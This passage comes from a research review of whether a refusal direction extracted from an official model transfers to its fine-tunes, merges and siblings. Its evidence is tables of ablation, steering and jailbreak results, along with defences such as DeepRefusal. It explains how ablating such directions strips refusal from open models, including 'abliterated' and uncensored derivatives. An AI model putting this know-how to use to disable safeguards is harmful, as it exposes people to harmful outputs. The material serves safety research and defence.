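| Distilled | not reported | 0.568 | 68% |
| Pruned | not reported | 0.295 | 91% |

The last column uses the cosine with the official model where there is one. The substitution matters little, since the two cosines differ by at most 0.011 for the three derivatives with both measurements.

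The distilled model's low score fits grimjim's hypothesis that distillation made SuperNova-Lite encode safety behaviour differently from the official model, but the two cases are not very alike. SuperNova-Lite had an official Llama teacher and was finally merged with the official 8B model, both of which should have kept it closer to the official direction. DeepSeek's distilled model learned from a reasoning model made by a company other than Meta. Xu and Sheng also don't state whether its training started from the instruct weights. If it started from the base model, it is a sibling of the instruct model rather than a fine-tune of it, and distillation may not be the main reason for the low score of 0.568.

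The pruned model's cosine of 0.295 has a similar problem. Red Hat (2025) describes this model as a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half of its parameters removed, and doesn't mention the instruct version. According to Neural Magic's *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-ultrachat_200k-2of4* (2024), the model card for a related release, the company made a chat version by fine-tuning the pruned model on conversations, which suggests that the pruned model was not already a chat model. If so, the low cosine reflects both the pruning and the lack of instruction training, and isn't enough to conclude that pruning an instruct model destroys its refusal direction.

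### Siblings trained in different ways

Community models are hard to compare because their developers rarely document everything they did. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, avoided this problem by training related models themselves. They trained each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate example answers. Reasoning training used answers that first explain why a request is safe or harmful. Preference training, using ORPO, relied on pairs of better and worse answers. They then extracted a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

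In all three families, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. All three kinds of training also moved the direction away from the base model's. In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and preference models' directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues plot the other comparisons as curves without stating their values in the text. Ablating the supervised model's direction from the preference model would leave 36 to 48 percent of the signal under the 1 − c² rule.

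Differences in training prompts can't easily explain this pattern. The supervised and reasoning models learned from essentially the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety. The preference models learned from a different set of 11,179 prompts because ORPO needs pairs of answers. The models with matching prompts did not end up closest, so the form of the answers seems to have mattered more than the choice of prompts.

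Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning training creates a different kind of refusal is less certain. The Gemma reasoning model wrote out its reasoning before answering both harmful and harmless requests, so whether it will refuse may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually extract the direction. This could explain why the measured direction differs, and a direction extracted at the end of the reasoning might be closer to those of other models in the family. The Llama results are some evidence against this explanation, because the Llama reasoning model often refused direct harmful requests without any visible reasoning, yet its direction still differed from those of its family.

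How similar the directions were also depended on the family. In Gemma, the directions from all three kinds of training moved closer together in the middle of the network, at layers 13 to 21, before separating again. In Qwen, only those from the supervised and preference models did so, and in Llama the effect was weakest. Nguyen and colleagues speculate that Gemma's models stay closer because Google trained the base model by distillation from a larger one, but they didn't test this. Some of the apparent divergence in Qwen may be noise. When they resampled the prompts, the trained Qwen models' directions had cosine similarities of only 0.7 to 0.8 between samples in the early and middle layers, compared with more than 0.9 elsewhere.

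These siblings had the same trainers and overlapping safety data, so they are probably more alike than an official instruct model and a community model trained from the same base. A company such as Meta trains in several stages and uses far more data than community trainers do. The results are therefore better evidence that siblings' directions can differ considerably than that their cosine similarity is usually 0.7 or 0.8.

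Similar directions also didn't guarantee similar behaviour. The Gemma models performed as follows on prompts designed to get around refusal and on harmless prompts that merely look dangerous:

| Training of Gemma 2 9B | Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference | 3.4% | 31.6% |

The supervised and preference models, with the more similar directions, refused harmless prompts at similar rates. But the preference model resisted jailbreaks far better.

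### Merges

The only evidence about refusal directions in merges is Xu and Sheng's similarity measurements. No study found so far has ablated an official model's direction in a merge and compared the effect with ablating the merge's own direction.

A simple model gives an idea of what the cosines should be. Suppose that a merge is an equal blend of the official model, with direction p, and another model, with direction q. If the two signals are equally strong and activations change roughly in proportion to the weights, the merge's direction lies halfway between them. Its cosine with p is then

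√((1 + k)/2)

where k is the cosine between p and q. For an official model and a fine-tune with a cosine of 0.85, about the average in Xu and Sheng's table, the formula gives 0.96. Merging a fine-tune with its parent should thus bring the direction back towards the parent's. If p and q were perpendicular, the merge would score 0.71.

The measured merges have an average cosine of 0.72 with the official model's refusal direction. This is close to the value for perpendicular parents, even though almost every family member that Xu and Sheng measured was much closer to the official model than a perpendicular parent would be. The official model may have made up only a small part of these merges, or none at all, and the other parents may have had stronger refusal signals or directions further from the official one. Activations may also fail to average in the way that weights do. Xu and Sheng don't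 list the merge recipes, so it's impossible to tell which of these explanations apply. The low cosines of popular merges are therefore not yet good evidence that merging itself disrupts the refusal direction.

One experiment suggests that the size of each parent's weight changes also matters. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary and Chaudhary (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B Instruct, one trained to refuse jailbreak prompts and the other to classify how harmful a request was. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of jailbreak prompts but classified at most 12.9 percent of requests correctly. The two sets of weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't just cancel each other. The refusal training had made consistently larger changes, and Choudhary and Chaudhary argue that these dominated the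 merge. By the same logic, a merge of an official model and a community fine-tune could take most of its refusal behaviour from whichever parent had the larger relevant changes. They measured weights and behaviour but not refusal directions, so their experiment can't show whether the official direction would still work on the merged models.

### Similarity and refusal in community models

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing official directions on a varied set of community models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, they extracted directions from the official instruct model and ran harmful requests through its derivatives. They then measured the cosine between each derivative's activations and the official direction. This alignment differs from a cosine between two directions, because an activation also contains everything else about the request. Even the official Llama model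 scored only 0.283 against its own direction. Separately, they measured how often each model gave harmful answers:

| Llama 3.1 8B model | Alignment with the official direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruct model | 0.283 | 11% |
| Configurable-Llama | 0.165 | 13% |
| Fireplace 2 | 0.088 | 36% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.074 | 28% |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | 94% |
| An abliterated version | −0.155 | 93% |

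Across the three families, models with lower alignment generally gave more harmful answers. Huang and colleagues turned the alignments into a score and tested it on 18 further derivatives. The score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not answer, and it ranked 83 percent of pairs of models correctly. The test was easier than it sounds because eight of the 18 models have "abliterated", "heretic" or "uncensored" in their names, and abliteration deliberately removes much of what the score measures. Models that developers changed for other reasons are harder to tell apart. Among the six Gemma models, the uncertainty was so large that the score may have ranked them no better than chance.

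Alignment can be a poor guide to behaviour. Nemotron Nano and Lexi-Uncensored-V2 have nearly equal alignments, but Nemotron Nano answered 28 percent of the harmful requests and Lexi answered 94 percent. When Huang and colleagues weakened the official Llama model's refusal in steps, a version with an alignment of 0.051 answered 45 percent of harmful requests, less than half of Lexi's rate. Lexi's refusal signal is still partly there, but fine-tuning may have stopped it from affecting the model's answers. Nemotron Nano still declined most requests with only about a quarter of the official model's alignment. Its refusals may depend on another direction, in which case the transfer would probably fail, but only an ablation could confirm that.

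Models with nearly identical refusal directions can differ in how much their refusal depends on those directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the versions of OLMo 2 1B that its developer released after successive stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. All of them refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and their directions were closely aligned with the final instruct model's. Yet ablating each version's own direction reduced refusal much less in the supervised version than in the later ones. If the final model's direction also had a weak effect on the supervised version, a poor match between the directions would not explain it, because the supervised version's own direction has a weak effect too.

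## Whether a transferred direction changes refusal

A high cosine similarity between two models' refusal directions is evidence that ablating one model's direction in the other will reduce refusal, but only running the ablation can confirm it. Few studies have done this and compared the result with ablating the target's own direction. In those that have, ablating the transferred direction sometimes removed as much refusal as ablating the target's own and sometimes removed almost none, even when the models were related in the same way.

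### How to test a transfer fairly

A fair test measures the target's refusal rate on the same harmful requests four times: before any change, after ablating its native direction, after ablating the transferred direction, and after ablating a random direction. The transfer ratio is then

(refusal before − refusal after transferred ablation) / (refusal before − refusal after native ablation)

Suppose a fine-tune refuses 90 percent of harmful requests before ablation, 10 percent after its native direction is ablated, and 30 percent after the transferred direction is ablated. The transferred direction lowers refusal by 60 percentage points and the native direction by 80, so the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. The ratio can exceed 1 because the native direction is only the best one the selection procedure found.

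The ratio does not measure the size of the effects, and it is too imprecise to be of much use when the native effect is small. If native ablation lowered refusal only from 90 to 70 percent and transferred ablation lowered it to 75 percent, the ratio would again be 0.75. With 100 test requests, however, each rate after ablation would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference between them.

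Ablating a random direction shows how much refusal disappears just because the ablation disturbed the model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But on the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the success rate of harmful requests from 22 to 45 percent.

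The test also needs to check that answers stay coherent. Young found that at most 0.6 percent of answers were degenerate in any original or edited model, which suggests that ablating a model's own refusal direction rarely makes its answers incoherent. Transferred directions are riskier because researchers choose them for their effects on a different model.

Finally, a guard model, a classifier trained to assess safety, is better than phrase-matching at identifying refusals but still makes mistakes. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared the guard model WildGuard with human labels on 1,148 answers to jailbreak prompts. WildGuard classified 212 answers as compliance that people had labelled as refusals, and made the opposite mistake only 10 times. If the judge misses the same share of refusals in every condition, the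 transfer ratio stays the same because both drops shrink by the same factor. The ratio is wrong only if that share differs between conditions, for example because an ablation changed how the model words its refusals.

### Siblings with the same training data

Chang and colleagues' ablation experiment comes closest to this design. They took three base models with 1 billion parameters, each from a separate pretraining run on the same data. They safety-trained four copies of each on the same examples, changing only the order. Each of the twelve resulting models therefore shares a base model with three others and comes from a different pretraining run than the remaining eight.

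The unmodified models answered 26 percent of plainly harmful requests on average, and ablating their native directions raised this to 94 percent. WildGuard judged the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. They also ablated other models' directions and calculated what they call the relative rise, which is the same as the transfer ratio:

| Source of the ablated direction | Average transfer ratio | Range |
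|---|---|---|
| Sibling from the same base model | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| Model from another pretraining run | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| Random (three targets only) | 0.031 | 0.010 to 0.048 |

Refusal directions from models that shared the target's pretraining run worked as well as the target's own direction. Directions from other pretraining runs did no better than random ones, even though the models had the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training. A direction evidently transfers unchanged only between models derived from the same earlier model.

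The ratios seem to vary around 1 mostly because some donors' directions were better than others. One model's own direction was relatively weak, raising the share of harmful requests it answered to only 88 percent. The same direction also reached about 88 percent on a sibling whose own direction reached 98 percent, a ratio of 0.87. When the model with the weak direction received one from another sibling, it answered about 98 percent, a ratio of 1.17. A ratio somewhat below 1 can therefore mean that the donor's direction was poorly chosen rather than that the two models represent refusal differently.

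The refusal directions of sibling models had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 at a fixed layer and token position. Under the 1 − c² rule, where c is the cosine similarity, about 10 percent of the refusal signal should remain after the transferred direction is removed, which fits the nearly complete transfer.

Another part of the experiment doesn't fit the rule well. Chang and colleagues used a fitted rotation to convert directions from other pretraining runs into each target's coordinates. For three targets, the rotated directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 to the target's best-matching candidate direction, but transfer ratios of 0.90 to 1.20. For three others, the cosines were above 0.9, but the ratios were only 0.59 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that removing part of the signal was enough to stop nearly all refusals in the first group, but they have no such explanation for the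 second. One possible explanation is that a cosine counts many dimensions that hardly affect refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that removing 85 to 96 percent of a steering vector's dimensions preserved most of its effect on refusal.

These siblings are about as similar as separately trained models can be. An official instruct model and a community fine-tune of the same base differ in data, training methods and often purpose, so a ratio near 1 is better read as the best case for siblings.

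### An official model and a less similar sibling

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested related models that differ more. From the Llama 3.1 8B family, they tested the base model, Meta's instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT. Other developers made Tülu 3 SFT by supervised fine-tuning of the base model on a public dataset, so it is a sibling of the instruct model. They also tested the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

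They followed the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests for extraction, and counted refusals on 100 other harmful requests. The ratios below are calculated from their figures:

| Target | Source of transferred direction | Refusal before | After native ablation | After transferred ablation | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 SFT | 98% | 1% | 36% | 0.64 |
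| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0.03 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Base model | 99% | 79% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Base model | 98% | 0% | 87% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 85% | 4% | 13% | 0.89 |

The Tülu direction removed about two thirds as much refusal from the official model as the native direction did. Allowing for sampling error in the 36 percent figure, the ratio is probably between 0.55 and 0.73. This is much lower than the ratios Chang and colleagues found among sibling models, but far higher than an unrelated model's direction would achieve.

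The same direction, which came from Tülu 3 SFT, lowered refusal by 62 points on the official model but by only 20 points on Tülu 3 SFT itself. Tülu 3 SFT evidently has other ways to trigger refusal, or Du and colleagues' procedure failed to find its most important direction. The supervised version of OLMo 2 1B, described in the previous section, was similarly resistant to ablation of its own direction. Labunets also found that training on more varied refusal openings makes ablating a model's own direction less effective. The largest drop in refusal at any point in training was 55 points for models trained with 8 openings and 37.5 points for those trained with 16. When ablating a transferred direction fails on models like these, the transfer is therefore not necessarily the cause.

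Du and colleagues did not report how the official model's direction affects Tülu 3 SFT, which is the case closest to community practice. The effect of Tülu 3 SFT's direction on the official model is a poor substitute, because the two models may depend on their directions to very different degrees. Ablating Tülu 3 SFT's own direction lowered its refusal by only 20 points, so with 100 requests, the ratio of the official direction's effect to that drop would have been very imprecise.

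### Directions from base models

Du and colleagues conclude that base models' refusal directions transfer poorly to instruct models because instruction training changes the direction. Their Llama and Gemma results support this. They present their Qwen result as further confirmation, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because the base model's direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as the chat model's own direction did.

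Damage from the ablation could explain some of the drop in Qwen's refusals, since the model has only half a billion parameters and random ablation affected even a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Du and colleagues did not run a random ablation to test this. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" and "I don't" at the start of an answer, and reported no coherence check. Their successes are therefore less certain than their failures, since a model that begins 95 percent of its answers with refusal phrases is almost certainly still refusing.

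The Llama base model's direction was also weak on the base model itself, where ablating it lowered refusal only from 21 to 17 percent. The base model refuses so few requests that it may be a poor source for a direction that controls refusal.

A general mismatch between the base and instruct models' coordinates is a less likely explanation for the refusal direction's poor transfer, because a truthfulness direction transferred well. Du and colleagues extracted this direction from the difference between true and false statements and used it to flip the models' judgements of whether statements were true. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own on all six test datasets.

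### Adding a direction is a different test

Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction in order to refuse. Adding the direction to harmless requests tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. Du and colleagues did both, and the transfer ratios often disagree. For addition, the ratio is the rise in refusals of harmless requests from the transferred direction divided by the rise from the native one:

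| Target | Source of direction | Ratio for ablation | Ratio for addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 SFT | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Base model | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Base model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 0.89 | 0.37 |

Adding the base model's direction made Tülu 3 SFT refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but ablating it had no effect on refusal of harmful ones. The angle between the transferred direction and the fine-tune's native direction may explain part of this difference. Suppose their cosine is c and both signals normally have strength s. Adding the transferred signal contributes sc along the native direction, while ablating the transferred direction leaves s(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.5, addition supplies half of the normal signal and ablation leaves three quarters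 of it. A model that refuses whenever the signal exceeds 40 percent of its normal strength would therefore refuse in both cases.

In Qwen, by contrast, ablation transfers better than addition. Vector length could explain this, because it affects addition but not ablation, and a base model that barely separates harmful from harmless requests might have a short vector. Du and colleagues don't report the lengths, so this is a guess.

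Adding a refusal direction and ablating it can give inconsistent results, even in the model the direction came from. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that ablating the native direction lowered refusal in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the direction made the Qwen and Llama models refuse benign requests and had no effect on the Mistral and Gemma models. Therefore, if adding a direction causes refusal, that is weak evidence that ablating it would reduce refusal, whether the direction is native or transferred.

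*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared parent models with their children in four model families. The researchers extracted a refusal vector from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, trained the checkpoint further with several methods, and steered each resulting model at a range of strengths with both the old vector and its own new one. In most cases the two vectors had fairly similar effects at each strength. One method, amplification forward steering, made both vectors less effective. This means the model had become harder to steer, since a change in the direction would probably have weakened only the old vector.

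### Official directions on fine-tuned children

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, provide the largest set of comparisons between the refusal directions of official models and those of their fine-tunes. To compare their defence, DeepRefusal, with existing ways of strengthening refusal, they attacked each fine-tuned model by ablating either the official model's direction or the fine-tuned model's own.

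Their other defences included plain refusal training; refusal training in which the model also learns to refuse after the beginning of a harmful answer; latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training; and Circuit Breaker, which suppresses internal activity associated with harmful content. The main test set had 500 harmful requests. Xie and colleagues report the attack success rate, so the ratios here use the rise in successful attacks instead of the drop in refusals:

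| Official model | Further training | No attack | Official direction | Own direction | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 0.2% | 70.8% | 83.5% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training with harmful openings | 0.6% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit Breaker | 0.4% | 48.0% | 1.2% | not meaningful |
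| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training with harmful openings | 0.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 7B | Circuit Breaker | 0.4% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal training | 0.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal training with harmful openings | 0.0% | 16.3% | 80.6% | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | Circuit Breaker | 0.2% | 7.9% | 66.0% | 0.12 |

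The official direction usually worked almost as well as the fine-tuned model's own on Llama 3 and Gemma, but not on Llama 2, so Xie and colleagues' conclusion that these attacks transfer strongly to fine-tuned models holds only for the first two families. Plain refusal training used the same dataset for all three families, but its transfer ratio was 0.98 for Gemma and 0.28 for Llama 2. The refusal-trained Llama 2 model still depended heavily on a single direction, since ablating its own made 73 percent of attacks succeed, but the official direction no longer matched it well. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned from the official one, and even knowing what data its developer used, is therefore not enough to predict the transfer.

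The Llama 3 model with Circuit Breaker gave the opposite result. With the official direction, 48 percent of attacks succeeded, but with the model's own direction, hardly any did. Xie and colleagues note that Circuit Breaker tends to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. The difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests may therefore mostly reflect that disruption rather than refusal. A developer who tested only the model's own direction would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe from this kind of attack.

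The Mistral 7B results can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio, because Xie and colleagues report no native results and took the "transferred" direction from the refusal-trained version instead of the official model. With this direction, 35.3 percent of attacks succeeded on the refusal-trained version, where it was presumably native, compared with 4.0 percent on the version trained with harmful openings and 0.2 percent on the Circuit Breaker version.

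All of these models had extra training to make them refuse more reliably, which is not usually the goal of developers of role-play or coding models. The refusal training was also light, with one pass over about 6,500 examples using a low-rank adapter. A community fine-tune with much more training could move further from the official direction, while one that avoids safety topics could move less. Xie and colleagues also ran no random ablation and don't say how they judged whether an attack had succeeded. But native ablation worked well on most of these models, so a generally insensitive test is unlikely to explain the low ratios for Llama 2.

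### Training a model to refuse without the official direction

DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when the official refusal direction is missing. Xie and colleagues extract the direction once, before training, then ablate it at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. The model therefore has to learn ways to trigger refusal that don't depend on that direction.

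A single setting, p, controls how often this happens. Each layer has a probability p of selection, and so does each token position within it. Ablation at a given location requires both selections, so its overall probability is p². Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama 3 8B:

| p | Locations ablated during training | Attack success, official direction | Attack success, own direction | Harmless requests refused |
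|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Ablating the official direction stopped working at a lower p than ablating the model's own direction. At p = 0.3, the transfer ratio was only 0.15, but the model was still about as vulnerable to ablation of its own direction as it had been without the defence. Refusal seems to have moved to a new direction that the usual extraction method could still find. Only at p = 0.5 did ablating the model's own direction mostly fail as well. A test using only the official direction would have greatly overestimated how well the defence worked at p = 0.3.

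DeepRefusal's result on Llama 2 at p = 0.5 shows the same problem. Ablating the official direction produced no successful attacks, but ablating the model's own direction made 36.9 percent succeed. On Llama 3, however, Xie and colleagues tried several other ways of constructing a refusal direction, and none succeeded on more than 1.3 percent of requests. Refusal in the Llama 3 model may be spread over many directions, or it may depend on one that these methods didn't find.

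Training against a direction that is recalculated as the model changes failed. The official direction succeeded on 69.3 percent of requests and the model's own on 75.8 percent. This training might have been expected to work even better because the model couldn't move refusal elsewhere, but Xie and colleagues found that the recalculated directions were unstable and often didn't control refusal, so the training may have been ablating the wrong direction.

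With this defence, Llama 3 refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous as ablation became more frequent. At the recommended setting, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, although its general-knowledge score hardly changed. Plain refusal training also lowered the MT-Bench score, to 6.27.

### Reasoning vectors in the same families

Research on mathematical reasoning gives some idea of whether partial and uneven transfer is peculiar to refusal. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics when added to the residual stream at every layer. They then moved the vectors between models in the same family. They divided the improvement from the transferred vectors by the improvement from the recipient's own, which gives the equivalent of a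 transfer ratio for addition:

| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics → instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Transfer between the instruct and mathematics models was generally the weakest, and in one case the vectors made the receiving model worse. Results also depended heavily on which model supplied the vectors. In all three families, vectors from the base model worked better on the instruct model than vectors from the instruct model did on the base model. This is another reason not to infer the missing official-to-Tülu result from the Tülu-to-official one.

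For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's reasoning vectors achieved 74 percent of the native effect on the instruct model. Du and colleagues' base refusal direction achieved 8 percent when added to the same model and 3 percent when ablated. The comparison isn't exact, because training optimised the reasoning vectors for their effect, whereas a refusal direction is a difference between averages. But together with the truthfulness results, it suggests that the base model's refusal direction transfers unusually badly, and that instruction training didn't make the two models' internal coordinates generally incompatible.

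### Tests on named community models

No study found so far reports refusal rates for a named community fine-tune after ablating both its official parent's direction and its own. The nearest result transfers a vector for a different behaviour, from a fine-tune to its parent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes trying to extract a vector for an "evil" persona from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to produce the examples needed, so the researchers extracted the vector from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tune with weaker safety behaviour, and added it to gpt-oss-20b.

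The average score for evil expression rose to about 62 at the best setting, but the standard deviation was 44, so the effect varied widely between answers. Some refusals also persisted. The experiment shows that a direction from a real community fine-tune can change its parent's behaviour, but not how much was lost in the transfer, because the parent's refusals left the researchers without a native vector for comparison.

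## How fine-tuning moves the refusal direction

Fine-tuning usually rotates a model's refusal direction away from its parent's, and much of the rotation happens early in training. But the amount of rotation is a poor predictor of how often the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. In one experiment, the refusal directions of two fine-tunes of the same model had rotated about equally far, yet one refused 15 percent of harmful requests and the other 99 percent. Fine-tuning can also change refusal in other ways, with different consequences for a direction transferred from the parent.

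### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning can rotate the refusal direction or shrink the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Even if the gap stays as wide as before, fine-tuning can stop harmful requests from activating the direction strongly. It can also stop the later layers from responding to the direction.

The earlier worked example had a harmful average of (4, 5), a harmless average of (1, 1) and a refusal direction p of (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the measurements a researcher might make in a child after each change:

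| Change | Harmful average | Harmless average | Cosine with p | Length of gap | Harmful average along p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Rotation | (1, 6) | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Smaller gap | (2.2, 2.6) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Weaker activation | (1, 1) | (−2, −3) | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Unresponsive later layers | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 6.4 |

The main risk to transfer is that fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction. If the parent's direction p and the child's direction have a cosine similarity c of 0.8, ablating p from the child leaves 1 − c², or 36 percent, of the signal. The rotated child may still refuse as often as its parent because its later layers may have adapted to the new direction.

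If fine-tuning shrinks the gap, the fine-tune may refuse less because the refusal signal is weaker. But the instruct model's refusal direction, p, still matches the fine-tune's own, so ablating p removes whatever signal is left.

In the child with weaker activation, training has shifted every activation by 5 in the direction opposite p. The direction and the gap are the same as in the parent, but harmful requests now produce the activations that harmless ones produced in the parent. A later layer that triggers refusal when the component along p exceeds 4 would no longer trigger it for harmful requests, and neither the cosine nor the length of the gap could be used to detect the cause.

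These measurements cannot detect whether the later layers have stopped responding to the refusal signal. Adding p to the child's activations can help test for this. It should restore refusal if the signal has only weakened, but not if the later layers no longer respond to it.

Any of the last three changes can produce a child model that hardly refuses. Ablating the parent's direction in that model is a poor test of transfer, because refusal stays near zero whether or not the direction is still valid. Ablating a random direction would give the same result.

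### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained each model on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations, with a low-rank adapter, for ten passes over the data. At several checkpoints, they extracted the direction again at every layer and calculated its cosine similarity to the starting direction.

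The refusal direction kept drifting in all three models, but it moved most sharply during the first pass, and the last five passes added much less. Du, Fan and colleagues attribute the fast early drift to the high training loss at the start, which changes the weights a lot. If they are right, even a lightly trained community fine-tune may have already gone through the fastest drift.

The drift also depended on the layer. In the Llama models it tended to grow with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but also large in the deep ones. Du, Fan and colleagues plot the cosines as curves without stating their values in the text, so the results show the pattern of drift but don't give a precise prediction for transfer.

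### Constraining the projection

To test whether drift causes the loss of refusal, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α × sum of |p·h_now − p·h_start|

Here p is the starting direction at each layer, h_start is an activation before fine-tuning, and h_now is the same activation during fine-tuning. The sum covers all layers and all tokens of the training answers. The penalty keeps each activation's component along p close to its original value, so it most directly helps prevent the weaker activation shown in the table above. It also reduced rotation, bringing the cosines closer to 1.

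A light penalty throughout training gave some protection. A stronger one gave more but interfered with learning the task, so the team also tried a strong penalty for the first few passes followed by ordinary training. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests, most of them using jailbreak techniques:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
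| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Reasoning accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every penalised version. Part of the improvement in the last row comes from the safety examples, which lowered the success rate on Llama 2 to 35.3 percent without any penalty. Du, Fan and colleagues don't report that comparison for the other two models.

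The team concludes that drift is one of the main causes of the loss of refusal. The penalty reduced both, but a strong penalty also restricts learning in general when the weights would otherwise change fastest, and the models gained little task performance during that phase. Applying the same penalty along a random direction would have shown whether the effect was specific to the refusal direction, but the team reports no such test. On Llama 3, a rival method that shifts early learning onto parts of the model less important for safety did slightly better than the early penalty, at 31.4 percent, without using the refusal direction.

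### Measuring rotation and size separately

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct first to complete code, then to summarise German texts, and then to answer science questions. Some of this training made the models refuse more, so the study can separate drift from loss of refusal.

One version of each model was trained only on the tasks. The other three were also trained on 500 extra prompts during each task, 350 of them harmful. The first of these was trained on refusals of the harmful prompts and answers to the harmless ones. The second was trained to match the official model's output scores on the same material, and the third combined both methods.

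Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then measured each child's direction at a fixed layer and ablated it on 60 harmful requests that they hadn't used for extraction. These are averages over three task orders:

| Model | Added to the tasks | Cosine with official direction | Length of gap | Harmful requests refused | Refusals removed by native ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Official model, no training | 1.000 | 2.89 | 72% | 42% |
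| | Nothing | 0.737 | 2.08 | 15% | −29% |
| | Example answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 99% | 19% |
| | Matching the official model | 0.976 | 2.92 | 70% | 32% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 94% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | Official model, no training | 1.000 | 2.77 | 97% | 69% |
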